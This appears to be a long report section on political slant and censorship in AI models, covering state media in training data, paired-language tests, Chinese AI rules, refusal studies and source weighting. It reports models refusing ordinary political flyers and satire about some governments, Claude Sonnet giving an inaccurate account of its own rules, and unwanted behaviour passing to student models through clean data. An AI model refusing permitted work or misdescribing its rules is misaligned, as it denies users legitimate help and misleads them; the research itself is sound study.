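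An institution's influence on a model also depends on what other text is available. People in many countries write about China in English, and they disagree with one another, but most Turkmen text about Turkmenistan's president comes from inside the country, where the government controls the press. Waight and colleagues expect an institution to have the most influence when it publishes a great deal, repeats the same phrasing, and writes in a language that has little other text and few speakers abroad. In a smaller test using vaccine schedules from more than 59 countries, the team found signs that public health bodies influence models in the same way.

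Shared tokens can't explain everything, because Ko's figures on Taiwan's status, from the opening section, differ enormously between Simplified and Traditional characters even though the two scripts share many tokens. Taiwan's press writes in Traditional characters, and its text probably outweighs Beijing's in that script.

### Commercial models in Chinese and English

If a commercial model has learned from Chinese state media, it should describe China's leaders and institutions more favourably in Chinese than in English. Waight and colleagues preregistered a test of this prediction. They asked GPT-3.5 the same questions in both languages and translated each pair of answers into a single language, so that nobody could tell which prompt had produced which answer. Nine research assistants then chose the answer in each pair that reflected better on the subject of the question.

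They chose the answer to the Chinese prompt 75.3% of the time on 70 questions about China, but only 52.8% of the time, no better than guessing, on 191 questions about other subjects. The second figure rules out a general tendency for GPT-3.5 to be more positive in Chinese.

The team extended the test to more models and six countries, using models instead of the assistants as judges. On questions about China, the judges rated the answer to the Chinese prompt as more favourable 68.8% of the time for Claude Sonnet, 72.6% for GPT-3.5, 84.0% for GPT-4o and 88.2% for Claude Opus. Each company's larger model had the wider gap. Answers about Russia and North Korea also tended to be more favourable in Chinese, while those about the United States and Britain showed no clear pattern. Correcting the judges' scores with a sample of human ratings barely changed the results.

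Questions written by researchers can be artificial ("Is Xi Jinping a good leader?"), so the team repeated the test with real ones that mentioned Xi or the Communist Party. It took 822 from WildChat, a collection of conversations that users shared in return for free access to ChatGPT, and 130 from two Chinese question-and-answer sites. Every model again answered more favourably in Chinese.

The team estimates that only 1.7% of the Chinese-language conversations in WildChat began with a question or request about Chinese politics. Nearly half of those political conversations asked the assistant to write something, such as a school essay or a document for work, and slant in that writing can reach readers who never used the assistant. About 30% asked for information or an opinion.

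### The 37-country comparison

For the last study, Waight and colleagues chose countries that are home to at least 70% of the world's speakers of their national language. Vietnam, Turkey, Poland and Norway all qualify. The team asked four GPT and Claude models about 134 questions per country, in both English and the national language, then compared the results with each country's score on the World Press Freedom Index.

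In countries where the press was less free, the models' answers tended to be more favourable to the government in the national language than in English. In the countries with the freest press, the answers differed little or were slightly less favourable in the national language. The researchers also asked the models about the United States and China in the same languages, and the pattern did not appear, which makes it unlikely that the models are simply more polite in languages such as Uzbek. Using Spanish instead of English as the reference language made little difference, and using Chinese changed the result only for Claude Sonnet.

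The study can't show that state media caused the pattern. Countries with unfree presses also differ from Norway in wealth, in how much their citizens write online and in how safely they can criticise the government online. The 70% rule excludes some of the languages that matter most in geopolitics, including Arabic, Russian and Spanish, because several countries share them.

### How much state-affiliated text the crawls contain

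Waight and colleagues traced one government's wording. Li and colleagues used web addresses to count pages from outlets in 136 countries in FineWeb, another open training dataset built from Common Crawl. State-affiliated media of every kind fell from 0.36% of all English pages in 2013 to 0.19% in 2025, while controlled outlets' share of English state-media pages rose from 39% to 93%.

The two findings are compatible because the 93% is a share of a very small and shrinking category. Multiplying the figures gives approximate shares of all English pages:

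| Year | Controlled outlets | Independent public broadcasters and agencies | All state-affiliated media |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | 0.14% | 0.22% | 0.36% |
| 2025 | 0.18% | 0.01% | 0.19% |

Controlled outlets have therefore gained only a little ground in the crawl as a whole, while independent ones have almost disappeared from it. The change came in two steps. In 2016 the number of controlled pages more than doubled while that of independent pages held steady, which took the controlled share to about 60%. Li and colleagues attribute the much steeper climb from 2024 to the crawler blocking described in the opening section.

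According to FDD, most major established news sites block AI companies' crawlers because the leading companies do not pay for access. Paywalls keep still more reporting out of reach. State-controlled outlets tend to stay free and open because they need subscribers less and their governments generally want people to read them.

A model trained on every crawl since 2013 will still have learned from a decade of BBC pages. The gap is widest for recent events, which older crawls cannot cover. The counts also leave out private newspapers, so the 93% is not a share of all news or of training data.

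Languages with little text on the web look very different, as these figures from the multilingual version of the dataset show.

| Language | Pages in the dataset | Share from state-affiliated media | Controlled outlets' share of those |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uyghur | 166,000 | 17.8% | 58.5% |
| Belarusian | 2.1 million | 7.8% | 59.9% |
| Norwegian Nynorsk | 1.2 million | 7.7% | 0% |
| Russian | 699 million | 1.0% | 94.0% |
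| Chinese | 636 million | 0.2% | 74.8% |

Most of the remaining Uyghur and Belarusian pages come from unlabeled outlets, and hardly any come from independent ones. The Uyghur figure also counts outlets affiliated with any government, not only Beijing. Nynorsk, one of Norway's two written standards, has almost the same state-affiliated share as Belarusian, but all of that share comes from independent public broadcasting. A large state-affiliated share is therefore not evidence of slant until someone has checked who controls the outlets.

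The Chinese figure of 0.2% is much smaller than the 1.64% of CulturaX that matched state-coordinated text. The datasets and lists of outlets differ, but the main reason is probably that Li and colleagues counted only pages on the outlets' own sites, so copies elsewhere, such as on a machinery maker's website, counted as ordinary pages.

### Does state media cause the slant?

Waight and colleagues accept that none of their six studies is decisive alone, but argue that state influence best explains the results of all six. Their best evidence of causation comes from Llama, and their best evidence about products people use comes from comparing languages. They can only infer the link between the two, because nobody outside the companies can remove state text from the training data of GPT or Claude and retrain the model.

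The slant could instead come from ordinary Chinese-language writing. People in China may describe their country more warmly than foreigners do, for reasons unrelated to scripted articles, and a model would learn that too. The Llama result gives this some support, because ordinary Chinese documents also moved the answers. But the state also influences those documents, because censors remove criticism from the Chinese web. What remains is friendlier to the government, even where officials did not write it. The evidence therefore supports a claim about state control of the media as a whole better than a claim about scripted articles alone.

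Post-training could also produce a gap between languages, for example if a company has fewer Chinese-speaking raters than English-speaking ones or instructs them differently. The 37-country pattern makes this less likely to be the full explanation, since developers would have to treat dozens of languages differently in a way that happened to follow press freedom.

English text has its own national perspectives, so it is not a neutral baseline. A gap of 25 points between Chinese and English shows that the answers differ, but not which are closer to the truth. When the team compared GPT-4o with the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 in the same language, DeepSeek was more favourable to China, Russia and North Korea, and GPT-4o was more favourable to the United States, Germany and Britain, so each model would look biased if the other were taken as the standard.

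### Results on newer models

The models in the paper were old by the time it appeared. The team collected the GPT-3.5 answers for its human raters in November 2023 and ran the 37-country study in early 2025. The team has since repeated several of the studies on newer models and posted the results on the project's website.

*Model Audit*, a page on that site, covers nine models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Grok 4.3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. Each answered 828 questions in both languages, and a panel of six model judges compared the translated answers. All nine described Chinese leaders and institutions more favourably in Chinese, so the language gap has persisted across several generations of models.

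DeepSeek V4 Pro had a small gap, with the Chinese answer winning 59% of the comparisons about China. This doesn't show balance, because its English answers were also strongly favourable to the Chinese government, describing the political system as "whole-process people's democracy", a Chinese Communist Party phrase. *Cross-Model Audit* addresses this by comparing different models' answers in the same language. In that comparison, DeepSeek V4 Pro was the most favourable to China in both English and Chinese.

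Less press freedom also went with more pro-government answers. Messing, a co-author of the paper, reports a correlation of −0.89 between the two across 38 countries, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relationship. That is very strong for social data, but a correlation alone doesn't show that one causes the other.

Refusals make the newer results harder to interpret. The paper included refusals in the judging, where they usually lost to real answers. The website's analysis drops any question the model refused in either language. According to *Cross-National Audit*, DeepSeek V4 Pro refused 33.6% of the questions in the multi-country test and GPT-5.5 refused 2.5%. The DeepSeek result therefore covers only the questions it answered, which may well be the less sensitive ones.

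Messing also reports that newer models memorise state phrases at much higher rates than the models in the paper. Larger models tend to memorise more, but the test also changed. *Memorization Evidence* explains that the newer models could write up to 256 tokens instead of 64 and were told to continue the text without comment. The scoring software also now accepts a match anywhere in the output. A longer output gives more chances of a match, so the size of the increase is uncertain. Comparing state phrases with ordinary web phrases within one model is more reliable, and the newer models still complete state phrases at least as often as ordinary ones.

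### How to run a paired-language test

Developers' own neutrality scores may not reveal differences between a model's answers in different languages. Anthropic reported that Claude scored 94% on the company's own test of political even-handedness (Fortune, 2026). A model could do well on such a test and still tell Chinese and English speakers different things, unless the test compares languages.

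Anyone with access to a model can make the comparison. The steps below follow the method of Waight and colleagues, with a few additions.

1. Choose a government and write questions about its leaders, institutions and disputed claims. Ask both "Is X a good leader?" and "Is X a bad leader?", because models sometimes just agree with the question. Include real users' questions if possible.
2. Write control questions about unrelated countries. If the model is more positive about those too, the language may be affecting its tone in general.
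3. Have a fluent speaker check that the two versions of each question mean the same thing. A word such as "China" or "reunification" can alter a question about Taiwan.
4. Ask each question in a new conversation, several times, with web search switched off. Then repeat the test with search on. Only the first run isolates what the model learned in training, but the second is closer to what users see.
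5. Record refusals separately and report them for each language. Dropping them silently can hide the largest difference between the two.
6. Translate every answer into the other language, so that the judge sees each pair once in each language without knowing which answer is the original. Randomise the order.
7. Ask which answer reflects more positively on the government in question. Use model judges from several developers, and have at least three people rate a sample.
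8. Calculate how often the answer in the government's own language wins, and compare that with 50%.
9. Compare the model with others in the same language, in case it favours the government in both.
10. Read the pairs that differ most and check their factual claims against evidence. A judge of favourability cannot tell whether the warmer answer is wrong.

The result becomes more precise as the number of questions grows. For a share *p* of wins over *n* questions, the 95% margin of error is roughly 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). A result of 75% has a margin of about 10 percentage points with 70 questions and 5 points with 300. Asking the same question ten times doesn't increase *n*, so the wins should be averaged within each question before calculating *p*.

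This test detects differences well but provides little evidence of their origin. A gap can come from slant learned in pretraining or from restrictions added in post-training, and researchers can examine the cause more closely when a model's weights are public.

### What developers could change

The evidence suggests that filtering state-affiliated sites out of the training data would do little to reduce slant in Chinese, because most of the copied text is on other sites. A developer could instead filter out text whose wording matches government scripts, which is how Waight and colleagues searched for copies. But this requires a collection of those scripts, which researchers in few countries have, and it would also remove some independent articles that quote officials at length. Neither filter can restore criticism that censors kept off the web.

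In small languages, filtering can also remove a substantial share of the training data. Removing every state-affiliated outlet from the Uyghur data would delete more than a sixth of it, and the model would probably get worse at Uyghur. Removing only the controlled outlets would still delete about a tenth.

Developers could instead keep the text and give it less weight, particularly where it repeats. FineWeb removes duplicates within each crawl but not between crawls. Li and colleagues found that its 79 million English pages from state-affiliated media fell to 21 million when they kept one copy of each web address. Models memorise repeated text more readily, so removing repeats should weaken the effect of stock phrases, including those on sites that no list covers. However, FineWeb's builders found that models trained on fully deduplicated data performed worse. Developers might remove only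 the repeated passages that match known scripts, though neither team has tested whether this reduces slant.

Adding independent text in the same language has somewhat better support. In the Llama experiment, ordinary Chinese documents moved answers towards the government less than scripted news did, so a mixture with more of them should produce less slant. The small gaps in countries with a free press also support this. Much of the missing English text exists behind blocks and paywalls, and developers could pay for it. Much less is available to buy in Uyghur or Turkmen, so developers might have to commission translations of independent reporting.

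A company could also close the gap between languages directly, by translating every question into English before the model answers or by training the model to answer alike in all languages. Users would then get the same answer in every language, but Waight and colleagues point out that the gap is only a symptom of the influence, which would remain. DeepSeek V4 Pro, for example, has a small gap but a strong slant. Buying independent text looks like the better first investment. It can also improve the model's knowledge of recent events, and unlike filtering, it doesn't require the developer to decide which governments' text to delete.

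## Finding censorship added by developers

Censorship that a developer adds after pretraining needs a different remedy from slant that the model learned during pretraining. More independent text might reduce the slant, but it would do little about questions the developer has trained the model to refuse.

### Telling censorship from learned slant

Learned slant and added censorship should leave different patterns, and four comparisons help to separate them.

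| Comparison | If the model learned slant from text | If the developer added censorship |
|---|---|---|
| Models from different countries, same language | Fairly similar answers, since developers draw on many of the same web pages | Models from one country stand apart |
| One model, two languages | A large gap | A smaller gap, because the restriction follows the topic |
| Sensitive and harmless topics | A warmer tone, with few refusals | Refusals and evasions on the topics that the government restricts |
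| Models released before and after a new rule | Little change | A sudden change |

None of these is decisive alone. Chinese companies probably train on more Chinese text than American companies, so a difference between countries could still come from the data. A developer can also train a model to refuse in only one language, which would produce a large gap between languages regardless of the training text.

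Censors also remove text from the web before any model is trained on it. Ahmed, Knockel and Greenstadt (2025), in *An Analysis of Chinese Censorship Bias in LLMs*, call the effect on models "censorship bias". They built a classifier that was 91% accurate at telling Chinese text that had passed through censorship from text that had not. They used it to test the most popular models and found evidence of the bias in all of them. A model with this bias may leave out a protest because its training data contained very little about it, even if no one at the company decided to omit it.

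Better evidence of added censorship comes from models that leave out facts they can produce, because missing training data can't explain the omission. Some models write out their reasoning before they answer. *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment* (2026), from the Bratislava think tank CEIAS, describes a study in which Qiu, Zhou and Ferrara compared DeepSeek's reasoning with its final answers. The final answers omitted or reworded sensitive facts that had appeared in the reasoning.

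Researchers can also download a model whose weights are public and run it on their own computers, where the company's filters don't apply. *R1dacted* (2025) examined DeepSeek-R1 this way and, according to CEIAS, still found censorship. Some of DeepSeek's restrictions are therefore in the model itself, in addition to any filter on its website.

### China's rules for generative AI

China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services took effect on 15 August 2023. As Pan and Xu (2026) explain in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, Article 4 forbids separatist content, incitement to subversion and anything that harms "the nation's image". Article 17 requires providers of services that could influence public opinion or mobilise people to complete a security assessment and file their algorithms with the Cyberspace Administration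 of China, the internet regulator, before launch. By November 2025, 611 services and 306 apps had registered, according to CEIAS.

Technical standards turn these principles into a test. A company submits 2,000 questions, and its model must respond acceptably to at least 90% of them, either by refusing or by answering within approved limits. The model may refuse no more than 5% of the harmless questions. The company must also maintain a list of at least 10,000 sensitive keywords.

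Colville, Yang and colleagues write in *Guided Intelligence*, a report by the China Media Project, a research group, that officials reportedly run extensive tests of their own too. The report reproduces sample test questions from a standards committee under the CAC. A question about promoting democratisation in Taiwan appears under separatism, and one about making art that blurs moral boundaries appears under terrorism and extremism.

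The test accepts an approved answer as readily as a refusal, so a study that counts only refusals will miss some of the censorship.

The CAC also acts after launch. During a campaign from April to July 2025, it reported that BaiChuan had stopped using questionable data sources and that other firms had improved their blocking of politically sensitive content. The rules therefore affect pretraining as well as later stages, and some of the slant a Chinese model learns from its data may result from regulation.

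### Pan and Xu's 145 questions

Pan and Xu used all four comparisons in one study. They wrote 145 prompts, each asking a model to "tell me about" a person, event, law or organisation in Chinese politics. They drew the subjects from events that censors had suppressed on social media, Human Rights Watch reports on China, and Chinese-language Wikipedia pages that the government had blocked individually. They tested four models from China (BaiChuan, ChatGLM, Ernie Bot and DeepSeek) and five from the United States (GPT-3.5, GPT-4, GPT-4o and two versions of Llama 2). They gave each model every prompt in 100 separate conversations, though they managed fewer with Ernie Bot.

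The researchers identified refusals by length and by phrases such as "sorry" or "I cannot", a method that agreed with human and model ratings more than 90% of the time. In Chinese, BaiChuan refused 60% of the time, DeepSeek about 36%, Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%. The American models refused between 0% and 2.8% of the time.

Some answers were completely inaccurate, meaning that they left out the key facts of a correct answer. Pan and Xu found three kinds among the Chinese models:

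- Refutation, in which the model disputes the question. One model replied that no official information showed Wei Jingsheng to be a democracy activist.
- Avoidance, in which it omits what matters. A model asked about internet censorship left out the Great Firewall, the system that blocks foreign sites, and wrote that the government manages the internet according to law.
- Fabrication, in which it makes something up. A model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned Nobel Peace Prize laureate, as a Japanese scientist known for work on nuclear weapons technology.

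The accuracy results are less clear evidence of censorship than the refusals. About 22% of DeepSeek's answers were completely inaccurate, but the figure for BaiChuan and ChatGLM was about 8%, within the GPT models' range of 6% to 10%. A model can also fabricate simply because it was trained on too little text about the subject. Response length is even weaker evidence. The Chinese models gave shorter answers on average even after Pan and Xu excluded refusals, but according to their supplement, DeepSeek's remaining answers were about as long as GPT-4's. GPT-4o's unusually long answers account for much of the difference.

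Pan and Xu then looked for explanations other than regulation. If Chinese training text caused the refusals, each model should refuse much more in Chinese than in English. All the models refused more in Chinese, but the gap between languages was much smaller than the gap between Chinese and American models.

Pan and Xu also identified 30 less sensitive topics, including Xi Jinping, Mao Zedong, the charity law and George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*. The Chinese models refused these much less often, so weak technology or general caution is unlikely to explain their refusals on more sensitive topics. But Pan and Xu chose the less sensitive topics partly by checking that Baidu, a censored Chinese search engine, returned information about them. The models' training data probably contained more about these topics too, so the comparison doesn't completely separate trained refusals from those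 caused by a lack of text.

The comparison by release date is weak because only one Chinese model in the study, ChatGLM, was released before August 2023. It had the lowest refusal rate of the four, but Pan and Xu acknowledge that its academic origins could also explain this. They also caution that their observational study does not establish that regulation caused the censorship. Still, the country and topic comparisons together fit deliberate restriction better than learned slant alone.

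Pan and Xu sent their questions to the models through a programming interface (API), so their results don't cover consumer apps. In manual tests, they saw Ernie Bot end a conversation and erase it from the user's history. Censorship can also affect questions that look harmless. DeepSeek refused to give travel advice about the Mutianyu section of the Great Wall, possibly because rock inscriptions nearby praise Mao.

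### The US government's talking-points score

The models in that study date from 2023 to early 2025. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Department of Commerce, has tested later ones with a different measure. Its benchmark pairs questions with Chinese Communist Party talking points, and the score is the average percentage of those points that a model's answers agree with. An answer that agreed with two of ten talking points would score 20%.

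CAISI tested Kimi K2 Thinking, a model from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, in November 2025. The model scored about 26% in Chinese, similar to DeepSeek's R1-0528, and 7% in English, with very low scores in Spanish and Arabic. The large gap between languages resembles learned slant, but Moonshot could also have caused it by concentrating its post-training on Chinese, the language its regulator is most likely to test. The scores don't show which explanation is correct.

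CAISI calls this a measure of censorship, but it counts agreement with the party. Under the stated definition, a model that refused to answer without repeating any official claim would seem to score zero, so anyone relying on a low score should also check the refusal rate.

A few difficult questions can also give a different impression from an average. Colville and colleagues ran Kimi K2 Thinking without internet access and found that it closely followed the Chinese government's position on Xinjiang, religious freedom and international relations. When they asked in English about organising protests across borders, without naming a country, it replied with the requirements of Chinese law.

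In September 2025 CAISI reported that DeepSeek's models echoed four times as many inaccurate and misleading party narratives as American models. CAISI later expanded the set of questions and talking points, so the Kimi scores are not comparable with that report's. CAISI's May 2026 evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro covers only capability and cost.

CAISI is a government body assessing its country's competitors. President Trump's AI Action Plan directs it to evaluate Chinese models, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced the September results with the words "American AI dominates". CAISI used American models as the standard of comparison and published no matching score for agreement with US government talking points. This doesn't make its measurements wrong, and other researchers have found similar behaviour. Comparisons within the benchmark, such as between Kimi's scores in Chinese and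 English, are more trustworthy than the claim that a low-scoring American model is neutral. The choice of talking points also matters, because an official claim can be true, and a model should not lose marks for agreeing with a true claim.

### Questions about other countries

Chinese models sometimes give Beijing's position when the question is not about China. When CEIAS asked Kimi K2.5 how Australia views the international order, the answer turned to the leadership of the Communist Party of China within two sentences.

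CEIAS asked four Chinese models the same 40 questions about each of 36 countries, and about Taiwan, which it analysed separately. The topics ranged from cuisine to surveillance. Claude scored each answer from 0 to 3 for unnecessary content about China. A score of 2 meant that such content had displaced much of the answer, and a 3 meant that the answer barely mentioned the country in question. These are the shares scoring 2 or 3 on the ten worst topics in April 2026:

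| Model | English | Mandarin |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 41% | 83% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 35% | 75% |
| GLM-5 | 8% | 62% |
| Qwen 3.5 | about 14% | about 14% |

The topic of a question affected the answer far more than the country or its relations with Beijing. Questions about food or geography usually got ordinary answers, while questions about human rights or political opposition often produced party slogans. This looks like a trained response to sensitive subjects. A model could also have learned the slogans from Chinese diplomatic text about other countries, which is formulaic, but the large differences between the four models suggest that developers' choices matter as well.

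The experiment has some weaknesses. CEIAS asked each question only once in each language and used a single model judge. It reached the models through OpenRouter, a service that passes questions to various hosting companies, which may add their own instructions. It also had no American or European model for comparison, though such a model probably wouldn't mention the Communist Party when asked about Australia.

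An Estonian intelligence report prompted the experiment. According to CEPA, a think tank that works on European policy, Estonian intelligence asked DeepSeek about Russian atrocities in the Ukrainian town of Bucha. DeepSeek's answer was vague about the killings and added that China had consistently supported peace and dialogue. Intelligence services have their own interests, but anyone with access to DeepSeek can repeat this test.

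### Guided answers

An answer that plays down criticism is harder to notice than a refusal because it can pass as a fair summary. Colville and colleagues call this "guidance", the Chinese Communist Party's term. They distinguish "hard propaganda", such as slogans and flat statements of the official position, from "soft propaganda", which minimises criticism or presents it as foreign bias. They tested models from ten companies, some Chinese and some building on Chinese models, and found guidance in every company's models. The Swedish government's Psychological Defence Agency paid for their report.

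Qwen2.5, an older model from the Chinese company Alibaba, discussed the Tiananmen Square massacre in several languages, so a quick check would have suggested little censorship. But it still repeated the Chinese Communist Party's position on human rights in Tibet. Its successor, Qwen3, aggressively defended the government's conduct in Xinjiang when asked in English, yet cited criticism from Amnesty International and Human Rights Watch in Thai and Hindi. A developer who tests only in Chinese and English could therefore miss differences in other languages, and a model's English answers are not always less guided than its answers in other languages.

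The researchers also compared the downloadable version of Kimi K2 Thinking with the one on Moonshot's website, which could search the web. On some subjects, the online version used foreign sources and gave more balanced answers. On others, it began a more balanced answer, then stopped and displayed a refusal. This suggests that search was counteracting the model's training while a separate filter removed some of the resulting answers.

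The study is qualitative. The researchers usually asked each question three times and judged the wording themselves, so "none were completely free" means that they found examples in every company's models. The study doesn't measure how often an ordinary user would encounter one.

### American models and foreign speech laws

American models also refuse some political requests more often when the government concerned is repressive. The Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026) tested ten models from six companies in March 2026. Meta created the Board to review its decisions on social media posts and pays for it through a trust. Meta had no role in this research, which included one of its models.

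The Board chose five countries that enforce laws against criticising the authorities (Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey) and five places that do not (Chile, Japan, Taiwan, Britain and the United States). It asked each model in English for a protest flyer and a satirical limerick about the leaders and institutions of each place, repeating every request five times. On average the models refused 34% of requests about the restrictive countries and 14% of those about the freer ones. Refusal rates differed widely between models, and the differences didn't follow the developer's nationality.

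| Model | Developer | Refused, freer countries | Refused, restrictive countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Anthropic (US) | 16% | 59% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | DeepSeek (China) | 7% | 35% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek (China) | 4% | 30% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Google (US) | 1% | 30% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | Meta (US) | 0% | 30% |
| GPT-5.2 | OpenAI (US) | 23% | 24% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Google (US) | 0% | 0% |
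| Grok 4 Fast | xAI (US) | 0% | 0% |

Claude Sonnet produced all five flyers criticising Donald Trump and all five criticising King Charles, but refused all five for each of Xi Jinping, the Saudi crown prince and the king of Thailand. In some refusals it said that it did not make such material about any political leader. Since it did make the flyers about Trump and Charles, a model's explanation of its own rules is poor evidence of what those rules are.

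Gemini 3 Pro cited Thailand's lèse-majesté law, which punishes insults to the monarchy, as a reason for refusing. This could have happened without any Thai official asking Google for it. Much of the training text about criticising Thailand's king concerns arrests and prison sentences. In post-training, developers then teach models not to help with things that are illegal or might get someone hurt. Together, these could lead a model to treat a joke about the king as dangerous for a user anywhere in the world. This explanation is plausible, but the Oversight Board could not establish the cause, and a deliberate company policy is also possible.

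Legal restrictions can't fully explain the refusal rates. Taiwan protects political speech, yet it had the fifth-highest rate of the ten places, mainly because of the Claude models. Those models may have learned to treat Taiwan itself as a sensitive subject.

The Board describes the refusals as extending repressive laws abroad, because it sent its requests from Australia. But the models probably saw only the text of the prompt, and the flyer request began by mentioning a protest in the country concerned. A model could reasonably have inferred that the user was there and that helping might endanger them. The limerick request contained no such hint, and most models refused it less often than the flyer request. A better test would state that the user lives in Australia and see whether the refusals stop.

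Under the definition used here, these refusals count as censorship only if a company introduced them to satisfy a government's restrictions, and there is no evidence of that for the American models. The same caution applies to DeepSeek's refusals to criticise the Saudi government, since its gap is close to those of Gemini 3 Pro and Llama. The refusals have the same effect on users whether or not they count as censorship. The Board wants companies to disclose government requests that affect their models, and to tell users when a legal restriction has shaped an answer. An operator can at least test for the difference by swapping the country in an otherwise identical request.

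### Slant towards Western governments

The Oversight Board also asked the models for opinions, such as whether the user should support a government and whether there were good reasons to protest against it. The models refused to answer 41% of these questions for both groups of countries. When they did answer, they were significantly more likely to recommend supporting the freer governments.

Llama 4 Maverick and Grok 4 Fast accounted for most of this difference. Llama described backing the US government as a civic duty and recommended against supporting any of the restrictive governments it gave an opinion on. Both DeepSeek models showed little difference between the two groups. However, all 60 of DeepSeek-V3.2's responses to the opinion questions about China's authorities were favourable to them.

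The preference is for freer governments rather than specifically Western ones. GPT-5 mini answered favourably about Taiwan's authorities 56% of the time, and Grok did so 49% of the time. But only 3% of Grok's 31 answers about American authorities and 2% of its 59 answers about Chile's were favourable. These samples are small, and Grok may answer most such questions negatively.

The models were more likely to say there were no good reasons to join a protest if it was in a restrictive country. Of these answers, 57% mentioned risk in their reasoning, compared with 12% for freer countries. A scorer who recorded only yes or no would therefore mistake some safety advice for support for the government.

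A model can have a preference without being slanted. If it withholds support from a government because that government jails its critics, it is relying on relevant evidence. Its answer becomes slanted if it overlooks similar conduct by a Western government. The Board did not test whether models do this, and the comparison of GPT-4o with DeepSeek by Waight and colleagues can't show this either.

Far fewer studies measure whether Western models agree with their own governments' disputed claims than whether Chinese models agree with Beijing's. An evaluator could adapt CAISI's method to fill this gap. People from several countries would list misleading official claims from Washington, London, Beijing and Moscow, with evidence against each claim, and the evaluator would test every model on the whole list. The claims should be recent. Any current model has been trained on text reporting that Iraq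 had no weapons of mass destruction in 2003, so its rejection of the official claim that Iraq had them is little evidence of how it would handle a new claim.

### Whether censorship survives retraining

Many companies build products on Chinese models because they are cheap, capable and free to modify. Colville and colleagues found that developers struggled to remove the Chinese government's line from these models. Abeja, a Japanese company, built a model on Qwen2.5. When asked in Japanese about abuses in Xinjiang, the model presented Beijing's denials alongside the allegations, and in one answer it wrote that it was inclined to support the Chinese government's position. Versions of DeepSeek that other developers had altered to stop refusing still gave answers slanted toward the official line.

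A 2026 experiment by CTGT, an AI company in San Francisco, seems to point the other way. CTGT trained "student" models on the output of a "teacher" model, a method called distillation. The teacher was DeepSeek V4 Flash, and the students began as GPT-OSS, OpenAI's family of downloadable models. CTGT's founder, posting as cgorlla, described the method in *Distilling DeepSeek into GPT-OSS doesn't transfer censorship. Try it*.

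The company wrote 152 pairs of prompts, each matching a Chinese subject with a similar one from elsewhere. One pair matched the Great Leap Forward with the Holodomor, the Soviet famine in Ukraine. A model that avoids all discussion of atrocities would treat both prompts alike, so a gap between them indicates a restriction specific to China. Four model judges scored the answers from 0 to 100, and their scores had a correlation of 0.948 with a sample of human scores. On the main political pairs, DeepSeek's gap was about 45 points. Every student's gap was within one point of the gap for the American model it started from.

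Albergotti (2026) reported the result in *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows*. The headline overstates the result, because the student models began as American models and had no Chinese censorship to undo. They also learned only finance from DeepSeek, using training data that contained nothing politically sensitive about China. CTGT sells distilled models, so it has a commercial interest, though Albergotti notes that the models it sells do not use Chinese models.

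The two findings are compatible because Abeja started from a Chinese model and inherited everything in it that further training didn't change, while CTGT added a narrow skill to an American model.

| What the developer does | Likely result | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Trains a Chinese model further | Some of the official line survives | Found in Abeja's model and others |
| Teaches an American model finance from a Chinese teacher | No inherited censorship | CTGT's experiment, with one teacher |
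| Teaches an American model politics from a Chinese teacher | The student copies whatever slant the answers contain | Not part of CTGT's experiment |
| Teaches a Chinese model finance from a Chinese teacher | Uncertain | CTGT plans to test this |

The last case is uncertain because a student model can pick up a teacher model's habits from unrelated data, an effect called subliminal learning. It appears mainly when the two models share their original weights. Konig, Kazmi and colleagues (2026) altered the behaviour of two teachers, one Llama and one Qwen, then trained students using only harmless data, and found that unwanted behaviour still carried over. Clean training examples therefore don't guarantee that a student will be free of its teacher's unwanted behaviour when the models are closely related.

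An operator should test the finished product as well as the model it was built on. NurAI, a Malaysian assistant built on DeepSeek, gave Colville and colleagues a balanced answer about Taiwan's history but reverted to Beijing's position when they added a stray apostrophe to the question. They also cite research in which censorship returned after developers compressed a model to make it cheaper to run. Tests should therefore include misspelled questions and several languages, and the operator should repeat them after every change to the model.

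## Weighing reports that conflict

An assistant that searches the web will often retrieve pages that contradict one another. Source weighting is how much a source's identity changes a model's belief in the source's claims. Experiments show that current models weigh sources, but partly by cues that have little to do with which source is right.

### What models do now

Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, gave 13 open-weight models two tables about the same fictional person, building or event. The tables differed in one detail, such as a date of birth, and the model had to choose between them. Because the subjects were fictional, the models could not rely on anything learned in pretraining. The researchers first showed the tables without sources. They then attributed each table to an invented source, such as a town's civil registry or a social media user, and measured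 how much the label changed the probability of each answer.

Across 7,440 pairs of tables, the models' overall ranking put government agencies first, newspapers second and individuals last. Eleven of the 13 models ranked both kinds of institution above named people and social media users. All the models also tended to favour the newspaper with the larger circulation or the account with more followers. When the researchers relabelled the circulation figure as an article number, the effect disappeared, so the models were not simply picking the bigger number.

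The finding about popularity may not hold in every setting. *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (Khan, Amani and colleagues, 2026) found that GPT-4.1-Mini seemed to favour accounts with fewer followers when asked to compare accounts directly, but accounts with more followers when choosing between articles. Asking a model which sources it trusts is therefore a poor substitute for observing how it uses them.

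Khan and colleagues also tested real outlets, using 3,855 news events from AllSides, each covered by a left-leaning, a centrist and a right-leaning outlet. They asked models to pick the best article. Swapping only the outlets' names noticeably changed which articles the larger models picked. Telling the models to ignore their preconceptions about outlets did little, and sometimes strengthened the preference for left-leaning and centrist ones. Writing "be impartial about sources" in a system prompt therefore probably won't help much.

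Repetition can matter even more than the source. Schuster and colleagues set a government agency against social media users, the sources at opposite ends of the ranking, and repeated the users' version in three ways:

| How the users' version appeared | Average shift from the result without repetition |
|---|---|
| Two tables, each from a different user | 34 points |
| Two identical tables from the same user | 30 points |
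| One table naming both users | 6 points |

Both kinds of repeated table reversed the ranking in every model. Adding a second user who agreed made little difference unless the table appeared again, so the models were responding mostly to repeated text and much less to how many people supported it. A government could therefore benefit from getting one dispatch onto many websites, even if the model ranks its news agency low.

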